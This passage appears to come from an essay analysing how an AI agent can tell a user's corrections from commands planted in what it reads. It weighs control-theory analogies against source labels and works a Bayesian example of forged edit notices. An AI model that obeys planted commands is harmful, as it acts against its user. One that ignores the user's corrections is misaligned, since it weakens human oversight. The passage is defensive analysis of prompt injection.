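S is undefined for a planner that works in text, because defining it requires inputs with sizes and frequencies, and a response that doubles when the input doubles. The instruction "Delete the old invoices" has no frequency and cannot be doubled, and adding the word "don't" reverses it. An agent's gain, or a waterbed effect between obedience and resistance, is therefore only an analogy, and no theorem implies that an agent that resists planted commands better must also ignore more of its user's corrections. A trade-off of that kind does appear when the agent has to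 guess the source of a text from its wording, as it did with force at a steering wheel. But a trustworthy label of the source reduces both errors, obeying planted commands and ignoring the user's corrections, which moving a threshold cannot do.

Statistical detection methods carry over better because they require probabilities, not linearity. Suppose a notice accompanies every change a user makes and, by mistake, 1 in 1,000 of all other changes. If other changes are 50 times as common as the user's, a notice raises the odds that the user made a change from 1:50 to 20:1. If only a user's edit could produce the notice, it would prove that the user made the change. However, the calculation assumes a fixed rate of false notices. Unlike wind gusts, which do not adapt to the filter that rejects them, a person who has learned to forge a notice will use it when it does the most damage.

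The indistinguishability result applies unchanged, because a language model's output depends only on the text it receives and on random numbers. A better model can make better use of the evidence available to it, for example by reading the version history or asking the user. If that evidence is also the same for a human correction and an environmental disturbance, the model will still do the same thing in both cases.
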